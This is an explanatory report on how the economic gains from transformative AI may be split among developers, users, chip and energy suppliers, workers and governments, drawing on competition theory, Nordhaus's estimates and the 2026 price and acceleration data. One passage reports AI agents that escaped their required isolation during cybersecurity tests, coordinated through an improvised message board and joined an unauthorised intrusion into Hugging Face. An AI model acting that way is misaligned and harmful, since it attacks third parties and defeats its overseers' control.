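# Who Gains from Transformative AI: Developers, Users, Owners and Governments

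## What does it mean for wealth from AI to accrue to its developers?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their leaders expect these systems to take over much of the paid work that people now do. Some of these leaders think AI could match human intelligence within five years, according to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. Forecasts of the economic effect vary widely. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) reports that some people at the leading companies foresee growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year, while economists are more cautious, pointing to the limits on building chips and data centres and to the slow spread of earlier technologies.

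In late 2026, AI systems often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Early in the year, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reported that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, succeeded half the time on jobs that would take a person about 12 hours. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, has about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than a tenth did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

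Much of the money now going into AI rests on a bet that whoever holds the most capable model will keep the value it creates. Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe and reject this bet in *Three theses on AI value capture*. *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?* recounts conversations with current and former OpenAI staff who dismissed worries about high running costs and interchangeable products because they expected OpenAI to reach human-level AI first. They may be right, but a technology can be enormously valuable without making its suppliers rich. *AGI companies won't profit from AGI* gives the example of water companies and electricity generators, which do not earn a profit merely because everyone needs them.

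### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI able to do most economically valuable work, with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The term refers to a technology's effects, while artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system with that range of ability, refers to what the system can do. Gertz and Kilcrease point out that either could arrive without the other. AI that automated enough office work might remake the labour market while still failing at tasks that people find easy, and an AGI that few organisations managed to use might change little. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses a stricter definition of transformative AI, which requires that unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. The choice of definition matters for any argument about wealth, because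 under the looser definition some workers still have labour to sell that machines cannot supply, and under the stricter one none do.

An AI developer is a company that trains leading general-purpose models. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who holds them and has enough compute can run it. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, and developers usually sell it by the token, a short piece of text. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and customers use it over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. The definition in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) also requires the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), a full account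 of the model's architecture and the code needed to run it.

Whether a model is hosted or open-weight affects how much its developer can earn from it. The provider of a hosted model can charge for every request and turn customers away. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of both powers, because any company with chips can then offer the same model at a lower price, unless the licence forbids this and is enforced.

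### Creating value and capturing it

Suppose a service is worth $100 a month to its user, costs $5 a month to run and sells for $20 a month. The service creates $95 of value, its worth to the user minus its running cost. The user keeps $80 of that, the difference between what the service is worth to them and what they pay, which economists call consumer surplus. The seller keeps the other $15. Value capture is the part of the value created that a given party keeps.

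The seller's $15 must cover fixed costs before any of it is profit. A developer bears these costs however many customers it has, and the largest are research and training new models. If a model cost $3 billion to develop, its developer would need 200 million monthly payments at this margin to recover the money. It may not have long to collect them. Gertz and Kilcrease observe that a better model and a comparable open-weight one usually appear within a few months.

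The price determines how a service's value is split between user and seller, and it depends on what else the user could buy. As Garicano and Saa-Requejo write, "willingness to pay is not the price." Suppose a service is worth $100 to the user. If a rival offers an equally good one for $6, the seller has to charge about $6 too, and the user gains about $94. If there is no rival and no tolerable substitute, the seller can charge $95, leaving the user $5.

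Their historical example is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI invented in the early 1970s. EMI's chief engineer won a Nobel prize in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed a rescue because it had reinvested all its scanner revenue in staying ahead of competitors. EMI's case was not unusual if the economist William Nordhaus was right to estimate that innovators usually keep only a few per cent of the value of their innovations.

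The price also affects how much value there is to divide. Suppose a second person values the same service at only $30. At a price of $20 both people subscribe, and the service creates $120 of value, of which the seller keeps $30. At a price of $95 only the first person subscribes, so the seller keeps $90 but the total value falls to $95. A developer with a monopoly could therefore grow richer while the world's gain from AI shrank. Agrawal and colleagues highlight a severe version of this problem in work by Athey and Morton, who model countries that import AI from a monopolist. Workers there can lose their jobs to the technology and also lose purchasing power to its foreign supplier, so AI that raises productivity can leave the country worse off.

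The full $20 counts as revenue in a developer's accounts even though $5 of it goes to running costs, so its sales can grow very fast while the company captures little. A high share price reflects what investors expect the company to capture later, and they may be mistaken.

### Who has a claim on the gains

A company is a legal arrangement, so whatever a developer captures, such as the seller's $15 in the example of the $100 service, ends up with its shareholders, lenders and staff. Shareholding is very concentrated. Growiec and colleagues cite estimates of the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares, and the ownership of technology start-ups is even more concentrated. Wealth from AI that goes to developers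 therefore goes by default to rather few people.

The $5 of running costs is income for the suppliers of chips, data centre space and electricity. Some of it may be rent, which is income above what is needed to keep a resource in use. Owners earn rent when their resource is scarce or protected from competition. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think much of the money is currently going to Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them, and to the three companies that dominate computer memory. The owners of land and energy, who supply the data centres, could charge more if chips became plentiful but suitable sites or electricity did not.

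The user's $80 is harder to trace, because the user is often a business. A law firm that uses AI to draft contracts in half the time may keep the saving as profit, or competition may force it to pass the saving on to clients through lower fees. Firms also differ a good deal in how well they can use AI to save time. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that the scarce resource is the ability to reorganise work. In their example of a tax authority that uses AI to look for fraud, existing models can already do much of the analysis, but officials must still legally justify every adverse decision and defend it on appeal. Larger firms seem to benefit more. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites research by Babina and colleagues, who found that US firms investing more heavily in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value,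 with the gains concentrated among the larger ones.

Consumers gain through lower prices and better services, and much of this gain does not appear in any accounts. Based on the figures for ChatGPT, about eleven in twelve weekly users pay no subscription. Gross domestic product adds up market transactions, so it largely misses the benefit of a free service. Coyle and Poquiz address this problem in the volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce.

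Workers do not share equally in the gains from AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) distinguishes between people AI replaces, people it makes more productive and people who build it, who gain the most. In the paper's model, total output rises during the transition, but the wages of replaceable workers fall in absolute terms, and their losses can exceed the gains from growth. Experiments on individual tasks are more encouraging. Noy and Zhang, for instance, found that participants who initially performed worse benefited more from using AI. But *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* cautions that higher output per worker is not evidence of higher pay. Whether pay also rises depends on how easily employers can replace workers and on workers' bargaining power.

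Governments, unusually, can set their own share by law. They already tax profits, wages and sales, and Growiec and colleagues survey proposals to tax compute, robots, tokens, land and energy too. A government may also own shares in AI companies, or buy AI services and gain as any other user does. These groups overlap. Someone with a job, a pension invested in shares and a ChatGPT account is a worker, an owner and a user, and may well lose in one of these roles while gaining in the other two.

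### Income and control

Who receives the income from AI is a separate question from who decides how people may use the systems, but discussions of who will "win" from AI often conflate the two. CIGI's *The Abundance Paradox* is more careful, separating the questions of who will own AGI's capabilities, who will capture the value and who will decide how to distribute it.

A firm can profit from AI without fully controlling who gets its products. Gertz and Kilcrease describe how semiconductor companies have made billions of dollars from the demand for AI chips. Yet the US government restricts their sales through export controls, which require a licence before a good, a technology or access to it may go to foreigners. A chip maker may therefore have to refuse a very profitable sale to a foreign buyer. AI developers can face similar orders. In June 2026, the US government cut off access to two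 AI models.

The reverse can happen too. Gertz and Kilcrease cite analyses which suggest that current models probably do not earn back the cost of developing and running them. Suppose a developer never makes a profit, but hospitals, banks and ministries come to depend on its hosted models. Its managers would still choose which requests the models refuse, which customers get the newest version and when to retire an old one. A government might hesitate to discipline such a company, or to let it go bankrupt. Gertz and Kilcrease describe a similar case when they warn that an AI provider could become too big to fail, though they have in mind a monopolist, which would more likely be profitable.

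Income and control affect each other. A rich developer can buy more compute and political influence, while a loss-making one has to listen to the investors who fund its losses. When a government restricts who may sell a model, the companies still allowed to sell can earn extra profit because they face less competition. But income and control are each weak evidence of the other. A developer with thin profit margins may still have power over its users, and a highly profitable one may be unable to defy a state.

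### The answers people defend

Five answers recur in the debate over who gains from transformative AI. The first is that developers win, because a company that gets far enough ahead, or makes it hard enough for customers to leave, can charge far more than its costs. *Up the Stack* argues that the second of these is the labs' most likely route to lasting profit. The second answer is that users win. *AGI companies won't profit from AGI* argues that recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems) would lead rival developers to nearly identical products, which would push prices down to cost. The third is that the owners of scarce inputs win. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, the share of income that goes to physical capital, such as compute and robots, rises towards 100%. The fourth is that states win, because they can tax, restrict or seize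 AI systems regardless of who legally owns them. The fifth is that wealth loses its importance, because AI brings about post-scarcity, in which most goods are so cheap to produce that nearly everyone can have plenty of them.

Several of these answers could be true together. Garicano and Saa-Requejo hold versions of two. They expect the gains to go to developers' customers, who can switch at will, and to their suppliers, who hold monopolies, rather than to the developers. The fourth answer is at least as much about control as about income, and a state could direct how people use AI while leaving most of the money in private hands.

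The answer may also change over time. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* models a monopolist whose profits grow too slowly early in the transition for a tax on them to cover replaceable workers' losses. In the same model, the sources of rent shift as AI becomes more productive. Two people could therefore give opposite answers just because one is looking at developers' profits in 2026 and the other is asking about 2040.

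## How could AI developers become rich and dominant?

The case for developer dominance starts from the world's wage bill. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026) puts white-collar pay at about $9 trillion a year in the United States and $30 trillion worldwide. Graylin, a technology executive who rejects the case, thinks many heads of AI companies and their investors expect the first developer to reach AGI to collect roughly that much, though most of them say so only in private. A complete case also has to explain why one company could outgrow the limits that stop other firms, why its rivals would not catch up, and how it would make money in industries where someone still has to build, move and grow things.

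### Charging up to the wage

An employer gains from replacing a worker with a machine as long as the machine costs less. Suppose an insurer pays a claims clerk $60,000 a year, and a model that can do the whole job costs $3,000 a year to run. A developer with no rivals could charge just under $60,000 and keep nearly $57,000 per clerk. Maresca (2025) writes in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* that when AI automates a job, the wages "flow to whoever controls the AI system performing that job."

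SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also owns the AI developer xAI. When it filed to sell shares to the public in May 2026, it claimed a total addressable market of $28.5 trillion and assigned 93 per cent of it to AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). A total addressable market is the maximum revenue available, as Reuters' *SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) explains, so SpaceX was not forecasting that it would earn this much. The figure is almost a quarter of world output, and about 80 per cent of it comes from what SpaceX calls enterprise applications. Graylin notes that the world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion a year on software and IT, and infers that the rest must be the pay of office workers whom the software would replace.

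Several things could keep the price well below the wage. The insurer has to reorganise its claims department before it can use the model, and if that costs $20,000 per clerk, it will pay at most $40,000 per clerk for the model in the first year. Competition from an equally good model would also push the price towards the $3,000 running cost.

The wage may also fall. Maresca's model rules this out by assuming that the total amount of labour stays constant when AI arrives. Each AI worker takes over a human's place and pay, which isolates the effect on distribution but also keeps labour as scarce as before. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper, instead assume that anyone who pays for the compute can run another copy of an AI worker, while human skill earns a premium because it is in fixed supply. In their numerical example, an AI of roughly average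 human ability enters an economy of fourteen people. All fourteen keep their jobs, but specialists' pay drops from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' pay from 2.41 to 1.30, in units where running one AI copy costs 1. Pay falls because the copies add output, which lowers the price of what the humans make.

A developer that sold millions of artificial clerks would lower clerks' wages, which cap the price it can charge. To collect anything like today's wage bill, it would need to have no close rival and to limit sales enough to keep labour scarce. Limiting sales would be hard to reconcile with an ambition to do most of the world's work.

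### Growing without the usual limits

The fixed cost of training favours large developers. If a model costs $3 billion to train, that is $300 per customer for a developer with 10 million customers and $3 per customer for one with a billion. The larger developer can charge less and still make a profit, which it can spend on a better model. But software and medicines have much the same cost structure, and no software or drug company has taken over the economy. One reason is that firms become harder to run as they grow.

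AI could weaken that restraint. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) argues that copies of a single AGI could profitably run much larger parts of the economy than any company does now. Rohin Shah, summarizing Dai's post, writes that coordination costs among human employees rise faster than headcount. People have their own careers to consider, and details get lost when they hand work over. Copies of one system could share the same information and aims. Dai adds that copies that all followed one person's intentions would be enough, so the system would not need an explicit mathematical goal.

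Imas and colleagues turn a similar idea into a formula. In their example, adding workers to a firm at first raises output per worker, because people can specialise. That gain levels off, and the burden of keeping up with colleagues takes over. The best size for the firm is

best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c measures how well its members coordinate. For the human specialists in the example, c is 0.75 and the best size is 6. At 0.95 it is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. Above 1 there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one, and in a large enough market a single giant firm does all the production. Skill at individual tasks does not appear in the formula. A cleverer AI makes a firm of any size more productive, but it takes better teamwork to make the firm want to grow.

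Current systems are well short of that threshold. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cemri and others in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, partly because they lost context when passing work along. Models have improved much since then, but in September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown still attributed less than a tenth of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination among agents. The paper also describes a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during cybersecurity tests improvised a message board, and 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So agents can organise on a large scale, but this is of little use to an owner who cannot control what they do together, and Dai's argument depends on copies that share their owner's aims.

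A giant firm also does not necessarily mean a rich developer. Imas and colleagues assume that any firm can rent AI copies at the cost of compute and that new firms can enter whenever they could make a profit, so even the giant firm in their model only breaks even. A developer could get rich from the economies of scale only if it kept its best copies to itself, or at least stopped other firms from renting equally good ones.

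### A lead that widens by itself

Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to think that the few months now separating a leading model from its rivals could become decisive. Suppose a follower stays three months behind. At today's pace, the leader is ahead by three months' worth of progress. If AI research assistants make both companies ten times as fast, the leader is ahead by what would take two and a half years at today's pace, so the follower's product is much worse by comparison. If only the leader speeds up, the follower also falls further behind in time.

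The best evidence on whether this has begun is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems and their developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

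METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration in AI development. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. People still do the most important parts of model training, where AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

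Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. The public estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from all developers. The tests consist largely of tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are running out of room to improve on them.

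METR studied only one company, though, which is the main limit on what its result shows about dominance. A doubling of speed at Anthropic gives it a growing lead only if OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers have sped up less, and METR did not measure their speed. If they have sped up as much, the delay between them stays the same, and the argument depends on how much a three-month gap is worth.

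It is also unclear whether the acceleration will compound. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, uses METR's estimate to work out how much faster researchers must be working. Progress in AI comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. On the simple assumption that the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas first, which raises her estimate to roughly ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times.

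Cotra's reasonable default is that using AI to speed up AI research will compound very quickly. Her figures can also support a more cautious view, since she estimates that a tenfold increase in research speed has only doubled progress. A shortage of compute for experiments accounts for much of the difference. A rival with more chips could therefore keep pace with a developer that rents its chips, even if the rival has a weaker AI research assistant. The leader's advantage will grow only if AI improves research faster than new ideas get harder to find, and if the leader can secure the compute to test those ideas.

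To become dominant, an AI developer must also keep its discoveries secret. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a study of how an AI leader might pull away economically, treats copying as the most serious obstacle. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, the announcement alone made it much easier for others to build similar systems. A developer that sells access to a model also lets competitors train their own models on its output. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper argues that leaks would stop once AI did the research, because no human would know the important secrets. That is possible, but it would mean the company's staff no longer understood their own product, and METR found that people at Anthropic still do the most important work.

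### Competing with the customers

A developer that is far enough ahead might earn more by using its best model to run its own businesses than by selling access to it. If it sells insurers a model that does clerical work, competition among them passes much of the saving on to policyholders. If it opened an insurance company instead, it could set premiums just below those of rivals still paying human clerks and keep the rest of the saving. It could do the same in law, accounting and drug design. Withholding the model would also prevent competing AI developers from training on its output and other firms from using it.

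Developers already hold models back for a time. METR's data included unreleased Anthropic models, and Mowshowitz reports that adding the most recent internal ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Refusing to sell a model at all is a much bigger step, because a developer needs sales to pay for compute and its customers could switch to a rival's slightly weaker model. Refusing makes sense only if the best public alternative is so much worse that insurers using it cannot match the developer's insurer on price.

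Dominating physical industry would be harder. In an appendix, Forethought considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first gain a monopoly on the most capable AI, for instance by automating research before anyone else and then buying up most of the available compute. Before that monopoly ended, it would have to acquire more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined. The world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, far too much to buy, so the company would have to build machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month for nine months, it would finish with $512 trillion.

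Forethought judges this plausible but unlikely. It originally estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months, and the company would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion even if the rest of the world built nothing. A later note calls faster doubling more plausible, because AI might improve well beyond AGI before the industrial expansion began. The company would still have to persuade or resist governments throughout, since factories on that scale could make weapons.

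Today's factory owners also have some bargaining power. Forethought imagines German manufacturers following instructions from American AI to build robots with their existing workers and machines. A single AI company could charge them a monopoly price and take most of the gain. If several AI companies competed for the business, the manufacturers might keep most of it, and the new robots would be in Germany. AI developers would probably depend on other companies and countries for their own supplies too, since Forethought doubts that any one country, let alone one company, could make advanced chips alone without a severe loss of output.

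The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a decisive jump by one developer is implausible. They think AI's economic effects depend on how fast organisations can adopt it, and that adoption is slow for reasons that have little to do with how capable the models are. METR's findings are evidence against the expectation that AI research itself would stay slow. They do much less to answer this objection, because however well models score on well-specified tasks, an insurer still needs a licence, a hospital's doctors still have to be persuaded and a power station still has to be built. A developer that entered these industries itself could avoid waiting for existing firms to reorganise, but it would still have to wait for permits, trials and construction.

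### The arithmetic of outgrowing the world

Simple compound growth makes dominance look surprisingly near. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to about $68 billion a year, and world output is near $120 trillion. Suppose the company's revenue doubles every year while the rest of the world economy grows by 5 per cent. The rest starts out about 1,760 times as large, and each year the company closes the gap by a factor of 2 / 1.05, or about 1.9. The number of years until the two are equal is therefore

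ln(1,760) / ln(1.905) ≈ 11.6

By then each would be about $211 trillion a year. The result is very sensitive to the growth rates but not to the starting point, since halving the company's initial revenue delays it by only 13 months.

| Company's growth per year | Growth of the rest of the world | Years until the company reaches half of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 200% (triples) | 5% | 7 |
| 100% (doubles) | 5% | 12 |
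| 100% (doubles) | 50% | 26 |
| 50% | 5% | 21 |
| 25% | 5% | 43 |

Doubling every year is slower than the industry's recent pace. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. But annual doubling would be hard to sustain. After nine doublings, the company's revenue would be about $35 trillion a year, more than Graylin's estimate of all white-collar pay in the world today. The remaining doublings would have to come largely from farming, construction, transport and manufacturing, or from goods that do not exist yet.

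The 5 per cent assumption is questionable too. If AI is useful enough for its sales to keep doubling for a decade, its customers should be gaining from it, and the rest of the world would grow faster. The table's third row shows how much difference an extreme version of this faster growth would make. Growth in the rest of the world would stay at 5 per cent only if the developer kept nearly all of the gains, which would require the same monopoly as the labour-bill argument.

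Comparing revenue with world output is also an accounting mistake. World output is the sum of value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. If a developer takes in $68 billion and spends $41 billion of it on rented chips, electricity and other supplies, it adds only $27 billion. If that proportion stays constant, its value added would reach half of world output after about 13 years, rather than the 12 calculated from revenue. To get there by selling only access to AI, the company would have to keep half of what everyone spends on finished goods and services after paying its own suppliers. It is hard to see how it could do that without entering other industries itself.

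A developer's revenue depends on its prices as well as its output. Graylin gives the example of bakeries that use AI to make ten times as much bread. If competition cuts the price of a loaf from $4 to $0.40, their revenue does not grow. Similarly, a developer could double its output every year without increasing its revenue if its prices halved each year.

Forethought's main argument, which concerns countries, relies on growth that gets faster as an economy gets larger. After AGI, a country could invest its output in more AI workers, who would produce more output to invest. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

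Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's initial size, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. A country with more than half of world output could then leave everyone else behind. One with a quarter could not, because the others could trade among themselves and grow faster as a bloc. A company that starts with less than a tenth of a per cent is much worse placed. If the same technology were available to everyone, its small size would make it fall further behind, so it would need AI that the rest of the world could neither buy nor copy until it had grown to more than half of the total.

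## Would competition pass the gains on to users?

Most innovators cannot stop others from copying them for long. The economist William Nordhaus tried to measure how much they earn in the meantime. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) concludes that producers captured a tiny fraction of the benefits of new technology and passed most of them on to consumers.

### What innovators have kept in the past

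Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are the profits firms earn by holding on to some of the returns from their innovations. Suppose a furniture maker finds a way to make a $50 chair for $40, and competition forces it to cut the price to $41. It keeps $1 of the $10 saving and its customers get $9. As rivals adopt the method even the $1 disappears, while customers go on paying less. In simplified form, the innovator's share of the total benefit over time is

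share = α × r / (r + λ)

where α is the part of the saving the innovator keeps at first, λ is the yearly rate at which competition erodes it, and r is the discount rate on future benefits minus their rate of growth. Using data on US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus put α at about 7 per cent and λ at about 20 per cent. With r at 9 per cent, the formula gives his result, which is that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the value they created.

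Nordhaus used this estimate to explain the dot-com bubble. In an example from the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Who Gains from Innovation?*, technology industries make up 5 per cent of the economy and their productivity growth jumps from 5 to 15 per cent a year. If entrepreneurs could keep 90 per cent of the gain, their companies would become $6 trillion more valuable, close to what happened to share prices between 1995 and 2000. If they kept only 2.2 per cent, the increase would be nearer $150 billion. Nordhaus calls the investors' mistake the alchemist fallacy. An alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold would be rich only until others learned the trick and the price of gold collapsed.

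An average over the whole economy may be a poor guide to AI, though. It covers restaurants and trucking firms, where thousands of businesses compete and good ideas are easy to copy, as well as drug companies with patents. Only a few companies train leading AI models. Even 2.2 per cent could also be a lot of money. If AI did all of the world's white-collar work, for which employers now pay about $30 trillion a year, that share would be $660 billion a year, nearly ten times Anthropic's current annual sales.

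### How undercutting works

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described what happens when two firms sell identical goods and compete on price. If one charges $5, the other can take all its customers by charging $4.99, and the first has a reason to charge $4.98. They stop only when the price reaches marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two sellers are enough to produce the price one would expect from hundreds. The result holds only if each firm can serve the whole market, buyers will switch to save a penny, and the firms do not collude.

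The same reasoning limits what the best AI model can earn when models differ in quality. Suppose the leading model is worth $10 per task to a user, a rival's model is worth $7, and each costs $1 to run. If the rival sells at cost, its users gain $6 per task. The leader has to offer at least as good a deal, so it can charge at most $4. Its margin is then $3, which equals the difference in value between the two models.

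| Value of the rival's model per task | Leader's highest price | Leader's margin | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | $10.00 | $9.00 | $0.00 |
| $7.00 | $4.00 | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| $9.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $8.00 |
| $9.90 | $1.10 | $0.10 | $8.90 |
| $10.00 | $1.00 | $0.00 | $9.00 |

The leader gains nothing when both models improve by the same amount. If they improve until they are worth $20 and $17, the leader can still charge only $4, and the user's gain rises from $6 to $16. The leader benefits only if the gap in value widens, which might happen if AI began to improve itself and a few months' lead became worth much more.

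Developers also have to recover the cost of training from these margins before the rival catches up. If margins stay too thin, some developers will stop training new models and the rest will be able to raise their prices, so competition this fierce may not last. Open-weight models would offer users some protection, since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. But an old model does less to hold down the leader's price as the leader's models improve.

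### Is inference a commodity?

*Up the Stack*, an August 2026 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur, argues that inference meets Bertrand's conditions unusually well. They looked at six industries that needed heavy investment in infrastructure: railways, electricity, telecoms, airlines, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. In the first four, the companies that built the capacity ended up with thin margins, and many went bankrupt. Telecoms capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years during the late-1990s boom. Prices then crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep 2 to 4 per cent of their revenue as profit.

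Cloud computing and chip manufacturing escaped the kind of competition that would pass gains on to users. Cloud companies made it expensive for customers to leave by charging fees to move data out and using contracts that commit them to a level of spending. TSMC gained a near-monopoly on manufacturing the most advanced chips.

Narayanan and Kapur do not think AI developers have either kind of protection when they sell plain access to a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make models that perform similarly, and hundreds of public benchmarks let customers see this. The companies' costs are similar too, because research methods spread quickly. Any developer can serve customers almost anywhere, whereas a railway might have been the only one in its valley. Developers can change prices at will, and cheaper models just behind the frontier make collusion difficult. Software that routes requests to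 different providers has removed most of the effort of switching.

They reject the idea that developers can make up for low margins with high volume. They cite estimates that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s, and assume that developers earn a net margin of 5 per cent and recover the money over five years. Recovering $4 trillion would take $0.8 trillion of profit a year, and therefore $16 trillion of annual revenue. Recovering $8 trillion would take $32 trillion of annual revenue, about a quarter of world output.

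This calculation probably overstates the revenue the industry needs. Net profit is what remains after all costs, which normally include a yearly charge for the wear and ageing of equipment, so a company with a 5 per cent net margin has already covered that year's share of its investment. The calculation works only if the 5 per cent is what remains before that charge. If 40 per cent of revenue remained before it, the industry would need $2 trillion to $4 trillion a year. That is still roughly 30 to 60 times Anthropic's current sales, so the essay's broader point holds.

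Narayanan and Kapur are describing a mature industry. Today, bigger training runs still produce better models, so developers have to spend their revenue on the next run, and a shortage of computing power lets them charge more than they otherwise could. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects this shortage to keep margins high, but Narayanan and Kapur's essay treats the shortage as temporary.

### How close the rivals are

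The leader's margin depends on how far the best model is ahead of the best alternative sold at cost, which is often an open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap in days. He compared each major open-weight release with the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as well on an index designed to compare models over time. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

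Earlier flagship releases were between two and six months behind at launch. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. The gap has not clearly widened or narrowed over the series. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

The lag may be longer on work unlike the public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Some open-weight developers may be training their models for the public tests. Raschka's method also leaves out closed developers' unreleased models.

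A lag in months does not translate directly into a price, because a three-month lead might be worth nothing to a company that summarises customer emails and a great deal to one that designs drugs. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. So the strongest open-weight model does not undercut every closed competitor, at least when its own developer sells it.

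### What has happened to prices

*OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) describes a price war between the two companies in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 per cent. Without the cut, Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. On 3 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Less than four weeks later it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf found performed about as well at a fifth of the price. Anthropic replaced its leading model with a better, cheaper one within three weeks.

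Average prices fell accordingly. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that an index from the data company Silicon Data dropped 54 per cent, from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to less than $1 in October. A second index, based on what businesses paid OpenAI and Anthropic, fell 48 per cent from its February peak. Neither index measures the price of a given quality of AI, because customers were also moving to cheaper models and agents were reusing more stored text, for which developers charge much less.

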